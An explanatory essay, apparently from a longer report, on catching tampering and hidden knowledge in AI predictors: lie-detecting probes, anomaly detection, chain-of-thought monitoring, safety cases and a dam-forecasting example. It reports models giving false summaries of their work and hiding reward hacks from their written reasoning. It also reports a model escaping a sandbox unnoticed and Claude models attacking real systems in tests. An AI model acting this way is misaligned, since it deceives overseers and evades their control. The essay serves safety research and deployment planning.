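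How people respond to an alarm also matters, because the alarm protects the owner only if the search can't pick another plan after setting it off. Suppose the SmartVault's search evaluates those million plans, and the 100 bad ones tamper with the camera and produce the best footage. The alarm catches 95 of them. If the search discards every plan that sets off the alarm, it will pick one of the five tampering plans that are left. If it picks the plan with the best footage first and the owner stops everything when the alarm goes off, the owner has a 95% chance of finding out about the tampering.

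### Probes in live use

Google has tested probes meant to detect when users ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). The probes read activations that Gemini already computes, and they effectively complemented classifiers that read only the text. Better probe designs improved performance substantially, and AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better programs, found some of these designs.

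Both the probes and the text classifiers still had difficulty generalizing to data unlike their training data. The researchers also monitored only what users sent to the model, not its replies, and some of their results had error bars too large for them to recommend a single design.

People can usually label a request for help with an attack by reading the prompt. Lies are harder to label because a wrong answer may be an honest mistake. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses transcripts in which a reply is labeled a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right.

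Its tests also include three kinds of lie that were not in the probes' training data. In the first, a user states a harmful purpose and the model denies knowing an answer it knows. In the second, the harmful purpose leads the model to choose a different answer from its usual one. In the third, the model claims the opposite of its established description of itself. A probe that had learned only to recognise instructions to deceive would probably do badly on these.

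*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reviews earlier work and notes that standard lie-detection methods often fail on new types of lie, particularly when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie. People most need a probe for those lies, since a careful reader could catch the others.

Some of the failures occur because linear probes cannot multiply two features together. *Beyond Liars' Bench* describes linear probes that confuse lying with negation. Let *c* be 1 if a sentence names the sky's real colour and −1 if it names another, and let *n* be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The sentence is true when *c* × *n* is 1 and false when it is −1. "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" are therefore both false, while "The sky is not green" is true. If the activations held only *c* and *n*, no weighted sum of the two could separate true sentences from false ones, so a probe trained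 on plain statements would learn *c* and get every negated sentence wrong. Probes that multiply activations together can represent the product. Oldfield and colleagues, whose work the paper reviews, found that such probes match or beat small neural networks of the same size on large safety datasets.

Another approach is to train a separate probe for each type of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the probe trained for a type was among the three best at detecting it in 8 of 16 cases. Many of the probes did well on several types, including evasion and forgery, so the probes probably share a more general signal of intent to deceive. Most of these results come from one model, Gemma 2 9B, in English. The paper leaves open whether the probes would work on agents that plan over many steps and use tools, which is how people increasingly use the most capable models.

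*Rift* (2026) reports the most encouraging recent result on transfer. A probe trained only on English lies separated lies from honest answers perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, with an AUROC of 1.000. The prompts that asked for lies were about 73 tokens long and the honest ones about 43, so the researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length and repeated the test. Probes also transferred between two ways of asking for a lie, a role-play and a game of bluff.

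But the models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and they lied only when instructed to. A probe could score perfectly by detecting the instruction to lie, which means much the same in every language. Padding the prompts rules out length as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out detection of the instruction.

Developers therefore have good reason to use a probe as an alarm in settings like those where they have tested it, and they should retest it whenever the setting changes. The scores above give them little basis for relying on it to catch lies that the model was not instructed to tell.

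### Disagreement among sensors

Extra sensors make tampering harder and can also supply examples of it. Suppose an attempt to fool three sensors succeeds on each one 80% of the time, independently. It fools all three 51% of the time, and one or two of them 48% of the time. Nobody can recognise a complete success from the readings, but after a partial success the sensors disagree, so at least one reading must be false. A developer can train a probe to distinguish partial successes from trusted cases in which the diamond really was safe. The developer hopes that the predictor's internal state looks similar whether the tampering fools two sensors or three.

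*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger and colleagues, 2023) turned this problem into a test for language models, with four text datasets. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome. When all of them are positive, a detector has to tell whether the outcome really happened or something tampered with the measurements.

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict each measurement, and also whether all of them would be positive. The model's accuracy matters because a detector that reads its internal state can find only what the model represents. The AUROC for single measurements ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 across the four collections, and was lowest where prediction was hard, such as judging whether code is correct. The detection methods beat simple baselines on most of the collections, but left plenty of room for improvement. Roger and colleagues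 tuned the methods without correct labels for the untrusted examples, but chose which methods to feature using those labels, which someone protecting a real vault would not have.

Real sensors also disagree when one of them breaks. If each of three sensors fails on 1 day in 1,000, and a thief tries to tamper on 1 day in 10,000, at most about 3% of the disagreements come from tampering.

*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) uses a causal model to separate false readings from real changes in how a system works. In a boiler, for example, a heater warms water and the warm water raises the pressure. If the thermometer and the pressure both read low, the water is probably cold and the heater is at fault. If the thermometer reads low but the pressure is normal, the thermometer is probably wrong. The paper treats the two faults as different interventions on a causal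 graph, which lets its method identify both the variable responsible and the kind of fault.

This works well for accidents, because a broken thermometer doesn't also lower the pressure gauge's reading. But someone who tampers with both instruments can make a false reading look like a real change. Tampering that makes every reading look normal leaves no anomaly to explain, and a search for good footage selects for this kind of tampering.

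### Outputs produced for unusual reasons

An alarm may not need any examples of tampering. In 2022, Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags an output if the model produced it for abnormal reasons. In the vault example, the predictor normally forecasts calm footage because no thief reaches the pedestal, but for the plan with the photograph, it forecasts the same footage because something is covering the lens. A detector could flag the different computation without identifying the photograph, so nobody would have to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones.

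An anomaly can be detectable in a model's probabilities even when the model doesn't mention it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered models' answers while the models were still writing them. In all 19 models, surprisal (the negative logarithm of a word's probability) rose after the change, meaning the models gave lower probabilities to the words that followed. Almost none of the models could identify what had happened. Those that did mention something odd attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. An alarm based on surprisal would have had a signal to detect in every model, although real typos would also trigger it.

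Mallen and colleagues tried a fuller version on their "quirky" models, which make systematic errors when the name Bob is in the prompt. For each question, they took the outputs of probes at every layer and joined them into a list *x*. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, to the lists from easy questions that named Alice. The alarm score for a new question was its Mahalanobis distance from the mean,

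√((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)).

This distance accounts for which probes usually agree. Suppose there are only two layers, and their probes' outputs each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both outputs are 2 above average, the distance is about 2.1. If one is 2 above average and the other is 2 below, the distance is about 8.9, although neither output is more unusual on its own than in the first case.

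The detector learned only from Alice's easy questions and then had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions, so a detector that flagged every hard question would fail. This is a sensible test because in practice people may have trusted data only for easy cases.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods may suit low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

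This is difficult partly because nobody can satisfactorily define what counts as one reason inside a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that current methods can identify which internal features are active. The mechanisms that produce those features lie in the network's parameters, and the same features could be active for different reasons.

A newer method, described in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), examines the parameters directly. It assumes that a defender has a finished model, no information about its training, and a trusted set of examples on which the model behaves normally. The method uses influence functions, which estimate how far two examples depend on the same parameters. Roughly, if small parameter changes that affect the model's output on one example also affect its output on the other, the two probably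 share a mechanism. The method looks for outputs whose mechanisms don't appear in the trusted set.

The alarm can go off for a good plan that works in an unusual way. If the SmartVault found a new way to trap thieves, the predictor would forecast calm footage for a reason that no trusted example shares, and the alarm would go off. The owner wants the search to find new and better plans, so the false alarms would come when the system was most useful. The owner could add each harmless plan to the trusted set, but would first have to find out that it was harmless.

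### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another language model, can check it for signs of trouble. The reasoning is in ordinary language and sometimes includes a plan that the answer leaves out. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs.

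In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended more work on monitoring models' written reasoning, but warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and might be fragile.

Written reasoning sometimes gives no sign that the model is about to make a false claim, so a monitor that looks for a stated plan to deceive will miss these cases. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, describes models that misrepresent the work they have done. Before giving a false summary, a model typically writes something like "Let me summarize what I've done." The researchers can't tell how much of this is intentional deception and how much is careless habit. Models that cheat more on tasks also tend to invent more answers to impossible questions, which fits a general habit but could have some other shared cause.

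Training can also remove the evidence. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacks (shortcuts that score well without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and no production model used it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report.

| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
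| --- | --- | --- |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Use of shortcut-related terms in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Judging the run by the reasoning alone would have shown a 61% improvement. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the 26% increase in their telltale features, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Shortcut-related terms fell much more steeply, which suggests that shortcuts still mentioned in the reasoning were described more briefly or in milder words.

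The change also made clean reasoning weaker evidence that a solution is honest. If 1 solution in 10 is a shortcut and honest solutions never mention one, about 1.2% of the solutions with clean reasoning would be shortcuts at the start, and about 3.9% by the end.

In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

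Penalising only a model's final output may still make its reasoning less informative. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports toy experiments that penalised models only for admitting in their final output that they had cheated. The models also stopped mentioning the cheating in their reasoning. Google's comparison run didn't show this effect, so it may depend on the task or on how the penalty works.

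*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* tries to identify the dangerous rewards in advance. A reward is "in conflict" with monitoring if the model can earn it only by making its reasoning less clear. In one task, models had to keep track of coin flips and were penalised for the length of their reasoning, but not for any particular content. They adopted abbreviations that made it ambiguous what they were reasoning about.

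### Reasoning that models no longer write down

A monitor of written reasoning works best when a model can't do the task without writing. Such tasks are becoming less common. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

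One of their tests gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model could solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they still have trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used only explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave topics out without being told to.

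Monitoring actions alone has also become less reliable. In a simulated test with the weakest safeguards, models tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

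OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that a pretrained model gets better at working without writing as its perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) falls, and with some changes to the network's design. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence that better prediction goes with more unwritten reasoning. This makes latent knowledge harder to find by reading a model's reasoning, because a model that predicts better needs to write less of it down.

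In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' limited control over their written reasoning as reassuring. By September, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki was writing that the company's ability to rely on monitoring this reasoning was "progressively diminishing". Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro already had very strong control over its reasoning when it was released, but no test for this existed at the time.

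Developers may be able to recover some of the loss. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which seeing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. If a model gives two answers equally often, and its reasoning lets a reader predict the answer 90% of the time, the reasoning carries about 0.53 bits of information about the answer, out of a possible 1.

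The method needs no labels or monitor, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy a monitor. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training, and monitoring improved for all three. The method also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded in this way.

But a reader can sometimes predict a model's answer from its written reasoning without learning the real grounds for it. If a planner wrote "the footage will show the diamond", the reader could predict that it would recommend the plan but would learn nothing about the photograph.

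### Learning what looks wrong to people

Alarms have the same labeling problem as the reporters that Christiano and colleagues describe. If the labels cover only tampering that people can see, training may produce a probe that goes off when the predictor represents something people would find suspicious. Such a probe would match every label but would not go off for the taped photograph.

Using disagreement among sensors to find training examples of tampering reduces the need for human labels, but it finds only tampering that failed to fool every sensor. A probe trained on these examples may learn the signs of clumsy tampering, such as a camera that shakes while someone covers it. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning has to recognise when a plan is dangerous. If a plan to fool the camera depends on unfamiliar physics, the reasoning could describe every step accurately and still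 look like routine maintenance.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is least affected by this because it needs no examples of tampering. However, it does need trusted examples of normal behaviour, which people choose. If a photograph fooled them while they were choosing these examples, the detector would learn to treat it as normal for the model to predict calm footage because of a photograph.

Developers can test for this problem with two groups of people. The first group devises ways to tamper with the camera, and the second watches the footage and labels what it notices. The developers train an alarm only on the second group's labels, then test it on the tricks that the second group missed. Detecting those tricks is better evidence than a high score on the cases the labellers caught, because it shows that the alarm has learned something beyond what they noticed. The alarm might still miss tricks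 that the first group couldn't have devised, and a large search over plans could find some of them.

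## Justifying a particular deployment

An alarm that misses one bad case in twenty may be good enough for one use of a predictor and far too weak for another, so an organisation has to justify each use separately. Dangerous industries do this with a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

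### Claim, argument, evidence, assumptions

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot carry out a cyberattack". Evidence consists of test results, field data and similar facts. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim, and it usually rests on assumptions.

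Developers can easily leave out the argument that connects their evidence to their claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for supporting a claim about cyberattacks directly with evidence. A model's failure on forty hacking tests, for example, would support the claim only if the tests were hard enough and the model was trying. A developer who writes out the argument has to defend both assumptions.

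Lee and colleagues explain why a safety case is harder to make for AI than for ordinary engineering. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, but AI developers discover many of a model's abilities after training. There is often no agreed right answer to test the model against, so developers argue that it is no worse than what people already use. A supplier may also change the model without telling the organisation that wrote the safety case.

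Feakins and colleagues object that many AI safety cases call a finished model safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to start with development and continue until the system is retired. Otherwise, a safety case may be "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made.

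### Published risk reports

The closest published examples from AI companies are risk reports, which cover a company's models in general rather than one use. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in a pilot report at Anthropic that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. They based this partly on the claim that Claude Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. In an independent review, METR replied that the claim did not specify which tasks it covered and did not apply to simple reasoning about misaligned goals, so the report might overstate how reliable monitoring is.

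METR (2026) agreed with a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 but called several of the supporting claims weak. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This record is useful evidence, but it wasn't available when Anthropic decided to release the model.

In February 2026, Anthropic began a series of reports that it expects to publish every three to six months. METR found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that it used a survey, and respondents to such surveys are often poorly calibrated.

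According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the next report raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that the company had previously failed to notice. The argument about misalignment relies heavily on the claim that the models are unlikely to be capable of undermining oversight undetected. Finding no sign of a serious plot is good evidence that there isn't one if that claim is true, but weak evidence if it is false, and nobody can check by asking the models.

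METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* differs in that an outside organisation assesses the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. This makes the companies easier to compare, but a customer still can't tell from the report whether a particular use is safe.

### A model that predicts reservoir levels

Suppose a water company owns a dam above a town. A gauge on the dam, close to one of the gates, measures the reservoir's level. The company's model takes weather data, the river's flow and a schedule for opening the gates, and predicts the gauge's readings for the next week. When the nearby gate is open, the water surface dips towards it, so the gauge reads lower than the level of the reservoir as a whole. The model has to represent this dip to predict the readings well, but it outputs only the predicted readings.

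The simplest use is advice. The model gives engineers a forecast each morning, they decide which gates to open, and the company scores the forecast the next day. The company could claim that the town's flood risk is no higher than under the engineers' existing method. It would argue that the model's forecasts are more accurate than the existing ones, that engineers can overrule them, and that a mistake will become apparent within a day.

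Daily scores can help justify the deployment, but the company has to calculate them carefully. If a forecast of high water leads engineers to open a gate, the level falls and the forecast looks wrong. The company should instead give the model the actual water releases and only the weather data available that morning, then score the resulting forecast.

A year of good scores also shows little about rare floods, because a once-in-20-years flood has only a 5% chance of occurring in any given year. The company could train a copy of the model without the records of several past floods, then test it on those floods. When the river rises higher than in any of those tests, engineers should return to their existing flood procedure.

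Advice doesn't require access to latent knowledge unless people infer too much from it. Suppose the dam starts to leak. The model might represent the loss of water, because the loss affects the gauge, without reporting a leak. If engineers took accurate forecasts as a sign that the dam was sound, they would be assuming that the model reports what it represents. They can avoid that assumption by inspecting the dam as often as they did before using the model.

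### Ranking five plans

The company could also have engineers write five release schedules and let the model rank them by the highest level each would produce. This use is justified only if all five schedules are acceptable, which engineers can establish with ordinary flow calculations before they see the ranking. A bad ranking can then do no more harm than the worst of the five schedules would.

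The forecast for the plan that looks best will still tend to be too optimistic. Suppose all five plans would produce the same peak level, and the model's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. On average, the peak under the plan that looks best will be about 12 centimetres higher than forecast. The company should allow for this when it sets a safety margin. It can also test the ranking by occasionally picking one of the five plans at random, since all of them are acceptable.

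One plan might rank first because it keeps the gate beside the gauge open. The company could learn this from the model only if it had access to the model's latent knowledge. But an engineer who knows the site can see which gates each of the five plans uses, and can correct for the dip in the gauge reading or reject the plan.

### Searching thousands of schedules

Now suppose a program generates 10,000 schedules, picks the one with the lowest predicted peak and operates the gates itself. With the same independent errors, the actual peak will be about 39 centimetres higher than forecast on average. More seriously, the search would favour schedules that keep water flowing past the gauge, much as the SmartVault's search favours plans that put a photograph in front of the lens. The lake could then be dangerously high even while the forecasts of the gauge were perfectly accurate and had excellent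 daily scores.

To justify this use, the company would have to show that the gauge is still a good measure of the lake under whichever schedule the search picks, and that the score leaves out nothing important, such as people on the riverbank when a gate suddenly opens. Spot checks on random schedules provide little evidence about the one the search picks. A second gauge at the far end of the lake, kept out of the score, would reveal the dip, but it wouldn't detect people on the riverbank. The company is therefore assuming that the score omits no serious danger that the model represents internally, and it can't check this without a reliable way to elicit latent knowledge.

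The company could make the search defensible by restricting it. Engineers might set limits on how far and how fast the gates can open, then calculate that no schedule within those limits could flood the town in the weather they have allowed for. Equipment separate from the model would enforce the limits. The model would then choose only among acceptable schedules, as it does when it ranks five plans. The company would lose any better schedules outside the limits, and engineers would have to take over in more extreme weather.

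### When to withdraw the model

The company should decide in advance what would make it stop using the model. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Use | Stop if | Fall back on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | The model's average error over 30 days is larger than the existing method's, or a reading taken by hand differs from the gauge by 5 cm | The existing forecasts |
| Ranking five plans | Either of the above happens, or engineers approve a plan they can't explain | The engineers' own choice of plan |
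| Unrestricted automatic search | The company has no evidence about hidden dangers, so it should not start | Ranking or a restricted search |
| Search within proven limits | The two gauges disagree by more than the expected dip, or the program requests a release outside the limits | A fixed release rule, applied automatically |

When a new version replaces the model, the company should also suspend every use until it has tested the new version, because the existing scores come from tests of the old one.

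Strict triggers will sometimes stop a good model. If a trigger has a 1% chance of going off by accident each month, it has about an 11% chance of doing so at least once in a year. The company can tolerate this only if the fallback works, so engineers need to keep practising the existing method.

### Checking the setting

Each of these arguments depends on assumptions about the setting, for example that the advisory model is not connected to the gates. People can check these assumptions directly, without knowing what the model represents, but they have to remember to do it.

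In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests, so the tests were safe only if the environments were isolated from the real internet. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the environments to it.

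Anthropic had first described three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, Anthropic thought Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In the September assessment, the company says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated. But separate copies of the model that saw the same computer outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to treat those outputs as evidence of a real system.

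Analysis of the model's internals gave only weak evidence that its statements might differ from its internal state, so what the model represented remains uncertain. It would have been much easier to find out whether the test computer could reach the internet, and people could have checked this before the test began.

The model's statements also made monitoring less effective. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A safety case that counted the isolated environment and the monitor as independent protections would therefore have underestimated the risk.

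Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on how the environment was configured. The company now asks outside testers to verify isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that the task can be solved, since agents often look for other routes when it can't. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that there is no internet. Testers should also monitor the model live and stop it if it goes outside the agreed limits.

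The water company needs similar checks. Before each trial of a search program, someone should physically disconnect the gate controls and confirm that a test command moves nothing. A message from the program saying it is offline would not be an adequate substitute. Someone should also regularly compare the gauge with a marked post in the lake.

### The risk of acting too slowly

Delay has risks too. If the town floods once in 50 years on average under the existing method, and following the model's advice would reduce that to once in 100, then in each year of delay the town faces a 2% chance of flooding instead of 1%.

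Lucassen and colleagues consider a much larger version of this choice in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), an essay on using predictors to reduce the risk from advanced AI. They weigh three risks. People may act so slowly that someone else builds a dangerous AI first. They may ask the predictor for so much that it predicts the work of a malign AI. Or their actions may cause a disaster directly, for example because a plan fails badly.

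All three risks have to be avoided, so moving risk from a large category to a small one can help. Suppose the chance of acting too slowly is 60%, the chance of predicting a malign AI is 1%, and the chance of direct harm is 10%. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is about 36%. A more ambitious request might lower the first risk to 50% and raise the second to 11%. The three risks still add up to 71%, but the chance of avoiding them all rises to about 40%. Further trades help until the first two risks are roughly equal.

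The same reasoning suggests when to ask for a prediction of a successful plan instead of simply carrying out the plan. Let *c* be the plan's chance of success and *m* the probability that the predictor gives to a hidden malign AI. On the essay's assumptions, asking for the prediction is better when *m* is below

(1 − *c*)/(2 − *c*).

The threshold is about 47% for a plan with a 10% chance of success and about 9% for one with a 90% chance, so people with a good plan have less reason to consult the predictor. The essay assumes that the real world contains no hidden malign AI, that a prediction of human success gives people what they need, and that a prediction of a malign AI's work is always disastrous. The first two assumptions favour the predictor and the third counts against it. The predictor is also poorly suited to a plan whose value lies in a political agreement, because it can output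 the text of the agreement but can't get anyone to sign it.

The water company faces little risk of predicting a malign AI, because its model predicts gauge readings rather than text that an AI might have written. But for a language model that writes research, reducing one of the three risks can easily increase another. Refusing every ambitious request would keep the second risk low but would not reduce the first.

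### Less careful users

A safety case covers a particular use of a model, so it doesn't constrain anyone who uses the same model differently. The water company might use its model only to rank five plans, while another dam's owner lets an identical model operate the gates.

The supplier could help by limiting how many forecasts each customer can request. With 20 a day, a customer could rank five plans but would need 500 days to evaluate 10,000 schedules. The limit stops working once customers have their own copy of the model.

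Hubinger and colleagues point out that a careless user may work for the organisation that built the model. Someone on the team might ask a powerful predictor about their future great-grandchildren, or about share prices in the year they plan to retire, and receive text that the model predicts a malign AI would write to manipulate them. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want controls ranging from filters on unsafe requests to organisation-wide plans.

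Other users will try to cause harm. Even a predictor that safely predicts human work could supply them with weapon designs from an imagined war. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations, surveillance and fraud. The company could intervene because it controlled access to its models. A developer who publishes a model's parameters gives up much of that control.

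### Competition with agents

The strongest commercial objection to restricted predictors is that agents may do the same work better. An agent can pursue a goal over a long period, try things and respond to the results. It also doesn't have to divide up a problem the way a human would. Training to predict text uses some of a model's capacity on details such as synonyms and formatting, which don't help it complete a task.

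Hubinger and colleagues reply that a predictor can plan for the long term by predicting people who plan, up to the limit of what people could do. It can also learn to direct its computation to the parts of a problem that matter. A prompt that fixes the format and style leaves fewer details to predict. However, they do consider the human way of dividing up problems a serious handicap.

Their reply looks weaker in 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merges into its production software. METR's assessment of agents inside four leading companies also shows that those companies already use agents in their work. AI research was one of the main uses Hubinger and colleagues had in mind for predictors, and developers are using agents for it. Models have also produced mathematics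 that specialists had failed to find for years, so a limit at human-level work now means giving up more than it did in 2023.

Companies have put far more effort into agents than into predictors, so the popularity of agents doesn't prove that predictors couldn't do the same work. But a company choosing a system today has to compare the products that exist. The restrictions could even increase risk if they waste much of a model's ability, because users might then need a more capable, and more dangerous, model for the same work.

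The objection is much weaker for the reservoir. The engineers need an accurate number, and an agent has no obvious advantage in producing one. It might have an advantage in operating the gates, since it could respond to a storm while the engineers were asleep. The company could match much of that speed with a night shift, or with an automatic search inside the limits its engineers have already proved safe.
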